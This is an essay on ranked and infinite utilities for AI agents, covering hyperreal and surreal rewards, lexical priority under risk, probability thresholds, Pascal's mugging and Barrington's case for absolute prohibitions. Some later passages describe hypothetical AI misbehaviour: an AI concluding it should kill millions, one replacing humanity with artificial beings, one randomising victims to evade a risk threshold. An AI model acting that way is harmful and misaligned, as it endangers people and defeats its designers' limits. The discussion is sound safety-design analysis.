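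In an environment called a Garden of Eden, an agent receives a reward of 1 at the start, loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action, and gets 0 on every other turn. Suppose one agent takes the forbidden action with 1% probability on each turn, and another does so with 99% probability. After n turns, their expected totals are 0.99ⁿ and 0.01ⁿ. Both approach 0 as n grows, so both agents' long-run expected total is exactly 0.

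To turn this into a result about intelligence, Alexander and Pedersen choose the programming language that determines the weights. They pair each environment with a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. Their two agents ignore rewards, so each agent loses in the mirror image whatever it earns in the original. In the chosen language, the two environments in each pair have equal weights, so their contributions to an agent's score cancel, except that the Garden has weight 1/2 and its mirror image has weight 1/4. An agent's score is then a quarter of its expected total in the Garden, so both agents score 0.

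Alexander and Pedersen's alternative measure keeps the sequence of scores after 1, 2, 3 and more turns and treats it as a hyperreal number. The careful agent has the larger score at every position, so it ranks higher under any free ultrafilter. Both scores are infinitesimal, but the careless agent's is infinitely smaller, since no finite number of copies of it adds up to the careful agent's. Alexander and Pedersen prove more generally that the hyperreal score differs from the original by at most an infinitesimal if expected running totals in the environments stay between −1 and 1.

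An obvious criticism is that the language was carefully chosen. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that more familiar languages lead to similar paradoxes, but they can't exhibit one because the sums are too hard to calculate. They also acknowledge that discounting later rewards would distinguish the two agents without hyperreals, but reply that Legg and Hutter had good reasons not to discount. A fixed time limit would also distinguish them, since after 100 turns the careful agent has a 37% chance of never having taken the forbidden action and the careless agent has almost none. Hyperreals are therefore useful here only if nobody is willing to choose a discount rate or a time limit.

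### Surreals from left and right sets

John Conway discovered the surreal numbers while studying two-player games such as Go. Each surreal number has a left set L and a right set R of numbers created earlier, and every member of L must be less than every member of R. The notation {L | R} stands for the simplest number, meaning the earliest created, strictly between L and R.

With both sets empty, { | } is 0. Then {0 | } is 1, { | 0} is −1 and {0 | 1} is 1/2. Continuing in this way gives every whole number and every fraction with a power of two below the line. With infinitely many numbers in the sets, the same rule gives the remaining real numbers and the infinite ones:

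ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | }
ω − 1 = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω}
ω/2 = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω, ω − 1, ω − 2, …}
√ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω, ω/2, ω/4, …}

ω is in the right set of ω − 1, so ω − 1 is less than ω. Replacing ω with ω − 1 in that right set gives ω − 2, and three more such steps give ω − 5, which is therefore also less than ω.

Conway's rule for addition shows that the third number, here called h, is half of ω. The left set of x + y contains each left member of x added to y and each left member of y added to x, and the right set is formed in the same way from the right members. The left set of h + h therefore contains h, h + 1, h + 2 and so on, and its right set contains h + ω, h + ω − 1, h + ω − 2 and so on. Because h is greater than every whole number n and less than every ω − n, ω lies between the two sets. Every number created before ω is finite and therefore less than h, so none of them lies between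 the sets. The simplest number that does is ω, so h + h = ω.

For the courier, route B is again worth R − 0.001ω, which is below 10 for every real R, and this requires no ultrafilter. Alexander considers surreals the most promising rewards for a generally intelligent agent, but he hesitates to call them practical because all but the simplest would need elaborate symbolic machinery. Conway constructs the surreals in stages numbered by the ordinals, and no single computable agent can understand notations for every computable ordinal. Alexander infers that any particular agent could handle surreal rewards only up to some stage.

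### Decisions with surreal values

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2021) develops a full decision theory from the surreal numbers, including a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with surreal utilities. The theory respects dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is never worse and is sometimes better. Suppose two gambles each give utility ω if a fair coin lands heads, but on tails the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. Both have expected utility ∞ in the extended reals, but in the surreals their expected utilities are 0.5ω + 2.5 and 0.5ω, so the first is better.

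Chen and Rubio apply the theory to Pascal's Wager. An old objection to the wager is that if heaven has infinite value, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as believing, since half of ∞ is still ∞. If heaven is instead worth ω and believing gives a chance p of reaching it, tossing the coin halves the value from pω to 0.5pω. If rival gods offer equally large rewards for incompatible beliefs, the better choice depends on which god is more probable.

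The theorem replaces the continuity axiom with a weaker one that allows the break-even probability to be surreal. For the courier with R at 20, route B is as good as route A when the chance of harm is 10/ω, because 20 − (10/ω) × ω = 10. No positive real probability is that small, so a robot that uses only real-valued probabilities still refuses every trade.

If the designers let the robot assign infinitesimal probabilities, it will again trade a risk of harm for earnings. Suppose it believes route B has a 1/ω chance of harm. The expected penalty is (1/ω) × ω = 1, and the robot takes route B once R exceeds 11. To keep the absolute protection of a ranked utility, designers must either exclude infinitesimal probabilities or rank the harm high enough that even an infinitesimal risk of it outweighs any earnings.

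A proposal on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, uses a thought experiment to motivate surreal utilities. A powerful AI offers you a machine in exchange for the life of a man called Frank. The machine can make unlimited seat cushions, paintings and other goods, but not minds. An agent that assigned a finite value to Frank's life and added up the value of the goods would accept if there were enough of them. If Frank's life is worth the infinite surreal number ω and each cushion has a finite value, no finite number of cushions is enough.

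The proposal runs into difficulty when the offer changes to an eternity of happiness. Each day of happiness has a finite value, but an endless supply seems to be worth ω, the same as Frank's life. In the suggested solution, the agent notices this "tier collision", checks what its owner really prefers, and assigns the eternity of happiness to a new tier between ordinary goods and Frank's life. The proposal describes this step as clunky and acknowledges that it breaks the linearity of utility. Linearity makes expected values meaningful, and an agent that reassigned values whenever a new offer arrived would no longer follow a fixed utility function.

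Critics in the discussion suggested using pairs of real numbers instead of surreals, with lives in the top tier and comforts below. The proposal's author later described it as Hausner's ranked utilities with surreal numbers "needlessly slapped on". That description is right for the white room. The surreals always allow another tier between any two, such as √ω between the finite numbers and ω, but a designer can add a tier just as easily by inserting another entry in a list.

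### Adding up an endless stream

Larger number systems have more to offer when infinite values come from adding infinitely many finite ones. Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* defines such a sum as the hyperreal whose sequence consists of the running totals. For an agent that earns something at every step, this gives:

| Earnings at each step | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
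| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, …, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | √ω, rounded down |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | 2^ω − 1 |

Doubling the reward at every step now doubles the total, and losing 1 at a single step lowers it by 1. Reordering finitely many steps does not change it. Because every loss counts, inserting a step worth 0 can change the total, as Lipparini's argument about endless streams requires. For example, if the agent waits one step before starting the stream 1, 2, 3, …, its total falls by ω.

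These totals show how large a penalty must be for an agent with no time limit. Suppose the courier loses ω for the harm and then earns 1 at every step forever. Its total is ω − ω = 0, the same as doing nothing. If it earns 2 at every step, its total is positive. The penalty is infinitely larger than any single trip's earnings, but endless earnings can offset it. A penalty of ω² would be enough if earnings per step have a fixed upper limit M, since total earnings can't exceed Mω. If earnings can double at every step, even ω² is too small, because total earnings can reach 2^ω − 1, which is greater than every finite power of ω.

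Ord's method doesn't directly cover streams whose individual steps have infinite value. A stream with value ω at every step seems to have a total value of ω × ω = ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, 7, … has running totals 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so its total is also ω², even though every step has a smaller value. Ord acknowledges the conflict and leaves it for further work.

For some streams the total also depends on the ultrafilter. If an agent gains 1, loses 2, gains 3, loses 4 and so on, its running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The total is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions form a large set and −ω/2 if the even positions do. The choice of ultrafilter, which nobody can fully write down, therefore determines whether the agent's life is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

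Ord describes several replies, including leaving such totals undefined and committing to one ultrafilter despite its arbitrariness. He prefers to assert only what holds under every ultrafilter. Then there is no answer to whether this life is better than nothing, but adding 7 at any step still makes it better by exactly 7. One stream is better than another under every ultrafilter exactly when its running total is ahead from some step onwards, which economists call the overtaking criterion. So if the designers only want to rank streams, they can compare running totals without using hyperreals.

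Other number systems would not remove the arbitrariness. Ord cites results by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Dubey about rankings of endless streams. If a ranking counts every improvement and is unaffected by reordering finitely many steps, it either leaves some pairs of streams unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them.

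### What is the St Petersburg gamble worth?

The St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, is a natural test for any theory of infinite utilities because every prize is finite but the expected value is infinite.

In the surreals, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no limit, because there is no smallest number above all its running totals. More generally, a set S of surreals with no largest member has no least upper bound, because if b is any upper bound, then {S | b} is a smaller upper bound.

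Ordinary limits fail for a similar reason. The running totals of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … come within every positive real distance of 2, but never within 1/ω of it, so by the usual definition they don't converge to 2 in the surreals. One could instead define an infinite sum as the simplest number above all the running totals. That gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. Removing the first 1 should then lower the total to ω − 1, but it leaves the same series, so the total is still ω.

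This objection is less serious for an agent with finitely many tiers. It can calculate the expected value of each tier separately, using ordinary limits of real numbers, and then multiply each result by its power of ω. This works whenever each tier has a finite expected value, even if there are infinitely many outcomes. It doesn't work for the St Petersburg gamble, where the earnings tier has an infinite expected value. Chen and Rubio also prove their theorem only for a finite number of states.

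Ord's hyperreal sums give the gamble a value, but the value depends on how the sum is arranged. If one adds the prizes in order of the number of coin tosses, each contributes 1 and the total is ω. Ord instead adds the contributions in order of the amount of utility, first for amounts up to 1, then up to 2, then up to 3, and so on. There are log₂ N prizes, rounded down, up to amount N, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω. A half chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much, as it should be.

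Doubling every prize, however, doesn't quite double the value. The prizes are now 4, 8, 16 and so on, each contributing 2, but there is one fewer of them up to any amount N, so the new total is 2 less than twice the old one. Other multipliers can make the result depend on the ultrafilter. As a possible remedy, Ord suggests arranging the prizes from worst to best and adding up their value over probabilities from 0 towards 1, so that multiplying every prize by some factor multiplies the total by the same factor.

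Giving the gamble any infinite value creates another problem. If the value is log₂ ω, for example, an agent should be willing to give up a guaranteed outcome worth slightly less than that to play. But every possible prize is finite, so the agent knows in advance that it will regret the exchange. A finite value is also a problem. If the agent values the gamble at 100, a version that pays only the first 101 possible prizes is worth more, at 101, even though the full gamble includes all of those prizes and others. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

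### Impossibility results for unbounded utilities

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* describes conflicts between unbounded utilities and plausible rules for gambles. One of these conflicts can be shown in a few lines, without assuming any particular number system.

Suppose there is a poor outcome X₀ and an endless series of better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each so much better than the last that an even chance of Xₖ₊₁ or X₀ is always better than Xₖ for certain. Let the gamble G give X₁ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8 and so on. If we replace every prize Xₖ with the even chance of Xₖ₊₁ or X₀, the new gamble G′ should be better than G, since every replacement is an improvement.

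But G′ gives X₀ with a total probability of 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. This is G with X₀ in place of X₁, so G′ should also be worse than G, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses only preferences, so using larger numbers for utilities doesn't avoid it. Ord's values must therefore break the rule about replacing prizes. For example, let X₀ be worth 0 and each Xₖ be worth 3ᵏ. Each replacement raises a prize's expected value by 50%, but Ord's method values G′ at 1.5 less than G because G′ lacks the 50% chance of winning 3.

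A commenter on Christiano's post replied that the problem comes more from combining unbounded utilities with probabilities that make expected utility infinite than from unbounded utilities themselves. The commenter seems to accept unbounded utilities if extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. This restriction would rule out the St Petersburg gamble but could still allow every finite mixture of permitted gambles. The courier's earnings, for example, could have no upper limit as long as their expected value was finite. An agent that gives some probability to every computable theory of its environment may have difficulty meeting this restriction, because the possible payoffs can grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

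Bounded tiers avoid the contradiction without giving up infinite penalties. Suppose the courier's top tier measures harm avoided, from 0 to 1, and its earnings tier is limited to a trillion. Harm is still infinitely worse than any loss of earnings, but no endless series of outcomes can keep doubling in value, because the values would soon pass 1 in the top tier or a trillion in the lower one. The rule about replacing prizes then holds even for infinite gambles, because the expected value of each tier is an ordinary convergent sum. The drawback is that the robot becomes indifferent to earnings above the limit. A function that levels off gradually would avoid this but would change the robot's attitude to financial risk, as the arctangent did.

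### Choosing between ω and its square root

Neither number system determines whether a harm should be worth −ω, −√ω or −ω². Ord notes that hyperreals may be rich enough to represent the value of a single infinitely important thing, but that his theory doesn't determine what that value is. He is prepared to choose ω by decree if there is no more natural unit, as metrologists once chose a particular metal bar to be the metre.

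If the courier's other values are all finite, replacing ω with √ω changes none of its decisions under real-valued probabilities, because both exceed every finite amount of earnings. Multiplying every utility by ω also preserves all the robot's preferences, just as multiplying by a thousand did.

The choice matters once the robot has a second infinite value. Suppose saving a life is worth ω, and the robot is considering a route with a 0.001 chance of saving one and a 0.5 chance of the harm. Staying put is worth 0.

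| Value of the harm | Expected value of the route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| −√ω | 0.001ω − 0.5√ω, which is positive | goes |
| −ω | −0.499ω | stays |
| −ω² | 0.001ω − 0.5ω², which is negative | stays |

If the harm is set at −√ω, the robot would accept a certain harm for any real chance of a rescue. This preference for tiny chances of the greatest prize causes its own problems under uncertainty. If the harm is set at −ω, the robot weighs rescues and harms equally, so it goes whenever a rescue is more likely than a harm. If the harm is set at −ω², it refuses any real chance of harm, however many lives are at stake. In the LessWrong discussions, one defender of surreal utilities called this freedom to choose the value a feature, since people can use the numbers to express any ranking they want. The designers still have to decide whether a life outranks the harm, ranks below it or trades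 against it at some finite rate, as they would with a ranked list.

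## Penalties against large rewards under uncertainty

A finite penalty, like an infinite one, can make the courier robot refuse a bribe. It leads to the same choices as a ranked penalty if the designers know how large the rewards can be and how small the differences in risk can be.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Let T be an option's expected value in the top tier and V its expected value in the lower tier. A ranked robot compares T first and uses V only to break ties. The designers could instead let the robot maximise a single number, W × T + V, where W is a fixed weight. Suppose they know two things about the options it will face:

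- If two options differ in T at all, they differ by at least δ.
- No two options differ in V by more than M.

Any weight W above M/δ then gives the same choices as the ranking. If one option has a higher T, the weighted term puts it ahead by at least W × δ, which is more than M, and a lower V can reduce that lead by at most M. If two options tie on T, their weighted terms are equal and the choice depends only on V.

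For the courier, T is the probability of avoiding the harm and V is earnings. If any two routes either have the same chance of harm or differ in it by at least 0.001, and their earnings differ by at most 10,000, W must exceed 10,000/0.001, or 10,000,000. If W were exactly 10,000,000, a route that earns 10,000 more but adds 0.001 to the chance of harm would tie with the safer route, which a ranked robot would prefer. Such a ratio is a weight gap, and Aran Nayebi's design for AI agents that accept correction relies on several.

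The weights grow quickly as tiers are added. Suppose the designers add a tier for undamaged parcels between harm and earnings, with values from 0 to 1 and any two different values at least 0.001 apart. A weight of 10,000,001 keeps this tier above earnings. The combined score from the two lower tiers can then vary by up to 10,010,001, so the weight on avoiding harm has to exceed 10,010,001,000. Each further tier of the same kind multiplies the top weight by about 1,000, so with five tiers it is about 10¹⁶. In the double-precision arithmetic most computers use, 10¹⁶ + 1 equals 10¹⁶, so rounding would erase small earnings from the robot's total. Absorption can therefore occur with finite weights too, unless the program stores each tier separately.

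For any fixed, finite list of options, a large enough W always exists, because finitely many pairs have a smallest non-zero difference in T and a largest difference in V. A robot on real streets has no such list. If rewards have no upper limit, there is no M, and for any penalty, some R outweighs it. If probabilities can vary continuously, there is no δ. With W at 10,000,001, an extra risk of 0.0005 lowers the robot's expected utility by about 5,000, so the robot accepts that risk for an extra reward of 6,000. Raising W reduces the extra risk the robot will accept for a given reward but doesn't eliminate it.

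Sometimes no finite weight gives the ranked robot's choice. Suppose the courier can choose its speed s, as a fraction of its top speed. It earns 10s, and the chance of harm is s² in a million. The weighted robot maximises

10s − W × s²/1,000,000,

which is highest at s = 5,000,000/W. With W at 10,000,000 it drives at half speed, and with W at a billion it drives at 0.5% of top speed. It drives at some speed above zero for every finite W. The ranked robot never leaves the depot, because any movement adds some risk.

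### Bounding the reward

Designers can't make the differences in risk larger, but they can limit the rewards. If the courier robot counts only the first 10,000 of its earnings on any route, then M is 10,000 whatever anyone offers. With W at 10,000,000, the robot never accepts an extra risk above 0.001. With W at 10¹², the limit is one in 100 million. In general, with a bounded reward and a finite weight, the robot never accepts an extra risk above M/W, but it trades smaller risks for earnings at a fixed rate. If it compares plans for its whole working life, the bound has to cover its total earnings. A thousand trips at up to 10,000 each make M ten million, which raises the necessary weight a thousandfold.

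In a note to *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith considers using a bounded utility function to represent the moral view that no number of mild headaches should outweigh a death. He gives one headache a utility of −1, two headaches −1½ and three −1¾, with each extra headache adding half as much as the one before. The total never reaches −2, so a death with a utility of −2 is worse than any number of headaches. Smith objects that this values people's wellbeing unequally, since the second person's headache counts half as much as the first person's.

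Uncertainty adds a more serious problem, because a bound then protects against large rewards only if it is far smaller than the penalty. On this scale, preventing two headaches has a utility of 1.5 and causing a death has a utility of −2, so an agent would accept up to a 75% chance of killing someone to prevent two headaches. This happens because the penalty is barely larger than the bound. If a death has a utility of −2,000,000 instead, preventing any number of headaches doesn't justify a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone.

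### The top tier decides everything

Consider two more courier routes. Route E has a 0.000100001 chance of harm and earns a million. Route F has a 0.0001 chance of harm and earns nothing.

| Route | Chance of harm | Expected list |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.000100001 | (0.999899999, 1,000,000) |
| F | 0.000100000 | (0.999900000, 0) |

The ranked robot takes route F and gives up a million in reward to avoid an extra risk of one in a billion. If it faced the same choice a billion times, it would give up 10¹⁵ in reward to prevent one harm on average. With a finite weight of 10,000,000 on harm, the extra risk lowers route E's expected score by 0.01, so the robot takes route E.

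This case is the main objection to ranked utilities because nearly every choice resembles it. Leaving a minute later, carrying a heavier parcel or turning left instead of right changes the chance of an accident by some tiny amount. Exact ties almost never occur, so earnings almost never affect the robot's decision, and it behaves as if it had only a top tier. If its estimates of risk are accurate only to one in a million, a difference of one in a billion is mostly noise, and the robot gives up a million in earnings for an option that is barely more likely than chance to be the safer one.

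The same difficulty affects moral theories that put one consideration above any amount of another. In Smith's example, a friend has a headache, and the short drive to buy painkillers has a one in 10 million chance of killing someone. If avoiding deaths ranks above relieving headaches, one has to leave the friend in pain. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outrank any quantity of lesser goods. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that any money spent on training artists has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If every such chance counts, all charitable donations should go to art, and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* addresses the idea that severe harms such as catastrophic climate change call for precaution instead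 of ordinary expected utility. The same problem arises here because most policies change the probability of such a catastrophe at least slightly.

Another argument for lower tiers is that they never worsen an ideal agent's results on the higher ones. A robot that cared only about avoiding harm would be indifferent between routes B and C, which have the same 0.001 chance of harm, though one earns a million and the other 50. Adding an earnings tier makes it choose the million without increasing the risk of harm. The argument is sound, but lower tiers make a difference only when the higher ones are exactly tied. They can also worsen a real machine's decisions, because time spent comparing earnings could have been used to estimate the risk of harm to another decimal place, which matters more under the robot's own ranking.

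### Actions with no expected difference

One reply is that the agent often has no reason to expect its options to differ in the top tier. If the courier is choosing between a blue label and a green one, it may know of no link between colour and harm. The expected harm is then the same for both, so a lower tier can determine the choice.

This reply works only while the robot knows very little. If it learns that drivers notice green slightly sooner, the tie disappears. An agent with better models of the world will find more of these differences, so the reply is weakest for the most capable agents. The reply also depends on treating two risks as equal when the agent doesn't know which is larger. An agent that assigns a precise probability to every event almost never finds two risks exactly equal.

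The robot could use several forecasts instead of one precise probability, and let the top tier decide only when all of them agree. Suppose it has two forecasts for three routes, with the chance of harm in millionths:

| Route | Harm, first forecast | Harm, second forecast | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| H | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| J | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The forecasts differ on whether G or H is safer, so the robot chooses G for its higher earnings. They also differ on whether H or J is safer, so it chooses H, again for its higher earnings. But J is safer than G under both forecasts, so the robot chooses J over G. It therefore prefers G to H, H to J and J to G, which violates transitivity and exposes it to a money pump.

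### Rounding small differences away

A simpler remedy is to treat two risks as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. Some learning algorithms do this with a margin called slack. The cycle can then occur with a single forecast. Suppose G, H and J have harm probabilities of 3, 2 and 1 in a million, with the same earnings as before, and the tolerance is 1.5 in a million. G and H count as equal, as do H and J, so the robot takes G over H and H over J. But G and J differ by more than the tolerance, so it takes J over G.

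Rounding each route's risk to a fixed scale avoids the cycle, because a route's rounded risk is the same in every comparison. If the robot rounds to the nearest millionth, routes E and F both have a risk of 100 in a million, and it takes E because it earns more. The drawback is that rounding creates sharp boundaries. Risks of 100.4995 and 100.5005 in a million also differ by one in a billion, but they round to 100 and 101, so no amount of earnings can make up for the difference. Such cases would be rare, since a boundary falls between two risks that close together only about once in a thousand cases.

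The lower tier now makes the robot somewhat less safe whenever the robot treats two different risks as equal and takes the riskier option because it earns more.

### Probability thresholds

Designers could also forbid an action only if its chance of causing harm is above some threshold, and let the robot weigh smaller risks against earnings. Huemer sees this as a middle course between forbidding any action that might cause harm, which would rule out nearly everything, and forbidding only actions that are certain to cause harm, which would rule out almost nothing because almost nothing is certain.

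*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) presents the best-known objection to thresholds. In its example, a skier is endangering several people, perhaps intentionally and perhaps not. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to kill the skier if the threat is unintentional, but one may shoot if the chance that it is unintentional is below the threshold. With two skiers, that chance may be below the threshold for each, while the chance that at least one of the threats is unintentional is above it. The threshold rule then permits each shot individually but forbids firing both.

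The courier faces the same problem. If its threshold is 0.001, it is allowed to make a delivery with a 0.0009 chance of harm, and then a second, independent one with the same chance. The chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9991², or about 0.0018, so a plan to make both deliveries exceeds the threshold. After a thousand such deliveries, each allowed on its own, the chance of at least one harm is about 59%.

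This violates Huemer's principle that if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The reverse problem arises when the top tier contains a good to promote. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold, so each gift on its own is a mistake, and the money should go to the poor. But the combined chance from both gifts exceeds the threshold, so the donor should support both artists.

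#### Adding up the risks

An obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of actions. After a delivery with a 0.0009 chance of harm, the courier would have only about 0.0001 of permitted risk left for later deliveries. Huemer applies this rule to criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, they will still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule forbids the whole system.

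It is also unclear whose risks to count. If a juror has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent, does she need stronger evidence at her next trial than the other jurors do? The question is even harder for software, because a company could replace one courier with a thousand copies, each with its own allowance, or reset a robot's allowance by installing a new version. The theory doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a copy, a fleet or a company, so designers would have to choose.

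In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that moral constraints protect individual people, so one shouldn't add up risks to different people. On this view, both of the courier's deliveries would be allowed if they endangered different pedestrians.

Huemer tests a rule of this kind, which forbids giving any one person more than a 10% chance of having their rights violated. A soldier in a just war has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, when there is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids only the first option, because no one in the building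 or the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk. An AI agent with this rule could make a harm permissible by choosing its victims at random from a large enough group.

#### Where to put the threshold

Thresholds also seem arbitrary. Why should an act with a 0.28 chance of breaking a promise be strictly forbidden if one with a 0.27 chance is fine? Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

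In his example, someone would rather watch a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise has the value +∞ and breaking one −∞. If there was no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. If p is the probability that there was a promise, painting is worth at least 20 with probability p, and the game is with probability 1 − p. Painting can therefore dominate only if p is at least 0.5. At that point painting is also at least as likely as the game to reach every other level of value, so 0.5 is the threshold.

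The 0.5 threshold comes from treating a kept promise as infinitely good and a broken one as infinitely bad. The courier's case lacks this symmetry because a safe trip on route A is worth only 10. If R is above 10, only route B has a chance of being worth R, so A never stochastically dominates B unless the harm is certain. Stochastic dominance therefore gives the courier's designers no usable threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would be far too permissive for serious harms anyway.

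#### Dropping improbable outcomes

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) defends ranked priorities by leaving very improbable outcomes out of the decision. Smith builds a similar rule into the calculation of expected utility. The agent drops every outcome with a probability below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then compares the expected lists. With a threshold of one in 5 million, the fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy is dropped, so the choice depends on relieving the headache.

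Smith then shows how this can go wrong. Someone has a pile of 10 million identical pills, one of them poisoned and the others painkillers, and could give one to a friend with a headache. The chance of poisoning is one in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so it is ignored. With ten poisoned pills, the total chance is one in a million, which is above the threshold. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, all ten are ignored and the rule still allows giving the friend a pill. If each harmless pill also counts as a separate outcome, every outcome is ignored and the expected utility is undefined.

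Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't solve the problem. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, the third three and so on, the ten outcomes have different values. They therefore stay separate, and each is improbable enough to be ignored. The rule would then forbid the gift when each poisoned pill kills one person but allow it when most of them kill more. Lee-Stronach's own threshold compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the decision. Barrington raised the same concern about ignoring improbable states in his thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022).

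Smith proposes measuring small risks by how abnormal an outcome is, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and working brakes would need a special explanation, so one may ignore that risk. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains one needs no such explanation, and dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change this.

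But the drive and the original pile of pills both carry a one in 10 million chance of death, and this rule permits ignoring the risk from the drive but not the risk from the pills. Designers would also need a ranking of events by abnormality, which an ordinary probability model doesn't provide.

Huemer prefers finite weights. If a violation that is certain to occur has weight W, a violation with probability p has weight p × W. Suppose the courier robot counts its expected number of harms, and the harms and earnings of its trips add up. If each of two trips is then worth more than staying at the depot, making both trips is too. The robot therefore needs no record of past risks and no rule about how to divide outcomes. However, a large enough reward can again justify the harm unless the designers bound the reward.

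### Infinite rewards at tiny probabilities

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for something much smaller. Suppose the stranger offers a trillion to the courier robot whose penalty is 1,000,000, in return for a trip that is certain to cause the harm. If the robot thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the stranger will pay, the expected reward is a billion, which exceeds the penalty, so the robot accepts. If the robot is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. Some promise will succeed unless the robot's confidence falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises.

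A ranked courier refuses all these offers, because the stranger is promising earnings and the harm is in a higher tier. However, the stranger can also make promises about the top tier. Suppose he tells the rescue robot, which ranks lives above money, that he will save one person if it hands over everything it has earned. If the robot gives his promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and nothing else affects its chance of saving a life, paying is worth (10⁻¹⁵, 0) and refusing is worth (0, earnings), so it pays. An agent with finite utilities gives in only to very large promises, but the robot gives in to the promise of a single life at any probability above zero. If the courier's top tier counts harms caused by others, it is vulnerable in the same way to a stranger who threatens to cause the harm himself.

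The robot might argue that the stranger is just as likely to let someone die if it pays as if it doesn't. But the lower tier would affect the decision only if the two probabilities were exactly equal, and even a slight difference between them would determine the choice.

The forum post *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* takes the argument much further. It claims that an outcome with infinite utility might exist, so its probability is above zero, and any agent that realises this will pursue it at the expense of everything else. One commenter replied that an action with a 99% chance of infinite positive utility and a 0.001% chance of infinite negative utility seems to have an undefined expected utility, so standard expected-utility calculations can't justify it. The expected utility is undefined in the extended reals. But in a ranked list where the two outcomes are worth 1 and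 −1 in the top tier, the action has an expected value of 0.98999 in that tier, so the objection doesn't apply to an agent with ranked utilities.

The post's conclusion still doesn't follow, because the post assumes that every agent's utility function assigns infinite value to some outcome. The same commenter added that a very capable mind might not care about infinite outcomes. An agent with a bounded utility function has no reason to pursue them.

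This problem also arises without ranked utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how tiny probabilities of an astronomically good outcome can dominate decisions in theories that count only consequences, and how tiny probabilities of breaking an extremely weighty duty can do the same in theories with strict duties. For the rescue robot, giving each life a finite weight limits the problem. If a life is worth 10,000,000, the robot refuses to pay 5 for a single life when the chance of saving it is below 5 in 10 million. The designers also need to limit how many lives one decision can involve, since the stranger could otherwise promise a billion.

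### Absolute prohibitions for AI

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that developers should train AI systems never to perform certain acts, however much value the acts would produce. One of his arguments is that when a system concludes it should do something terrible, the conclusion is evidence that the system is misaligned. Suppose an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people. Either its designers really would want this, or it is misaligned. If the prior probability that the designers would want this is one in a billion, and the prior probability of a misalignment that leads to this conclusion is one in 1,000, then misalignment is a million times more likely. The system might estimate an enormous benefit, but the estimate is suspect because the system may be misaligned. This argument directly addresses the problem of large rewards without requiring the killing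 to be infinitely bad.

Barrington also considers a future in which the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could make a million artificial beings ten times happier. A system that maximises wellbeing might replace humanity with them. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are more valuable than any number of such beings. Barrington assumes for the argument that this belief is false, so a capable learner might discover the error, or might hold on to the belief and draw other false conclusions from it. A prohibition lets the system believe the truth without acting on it. Prohibitions could also stop a system that learns by trial and error from trying a catastrophic act even once. (Barrington's remaining argument concerns shutdown.)

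Barrington modifies the ranked list to handle risk. The system calculates the expected violation of its duties for each option, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number n, and uses expected value to break ties. Harm also counts in the value tier, so a less risky option is still better, other things being equal.

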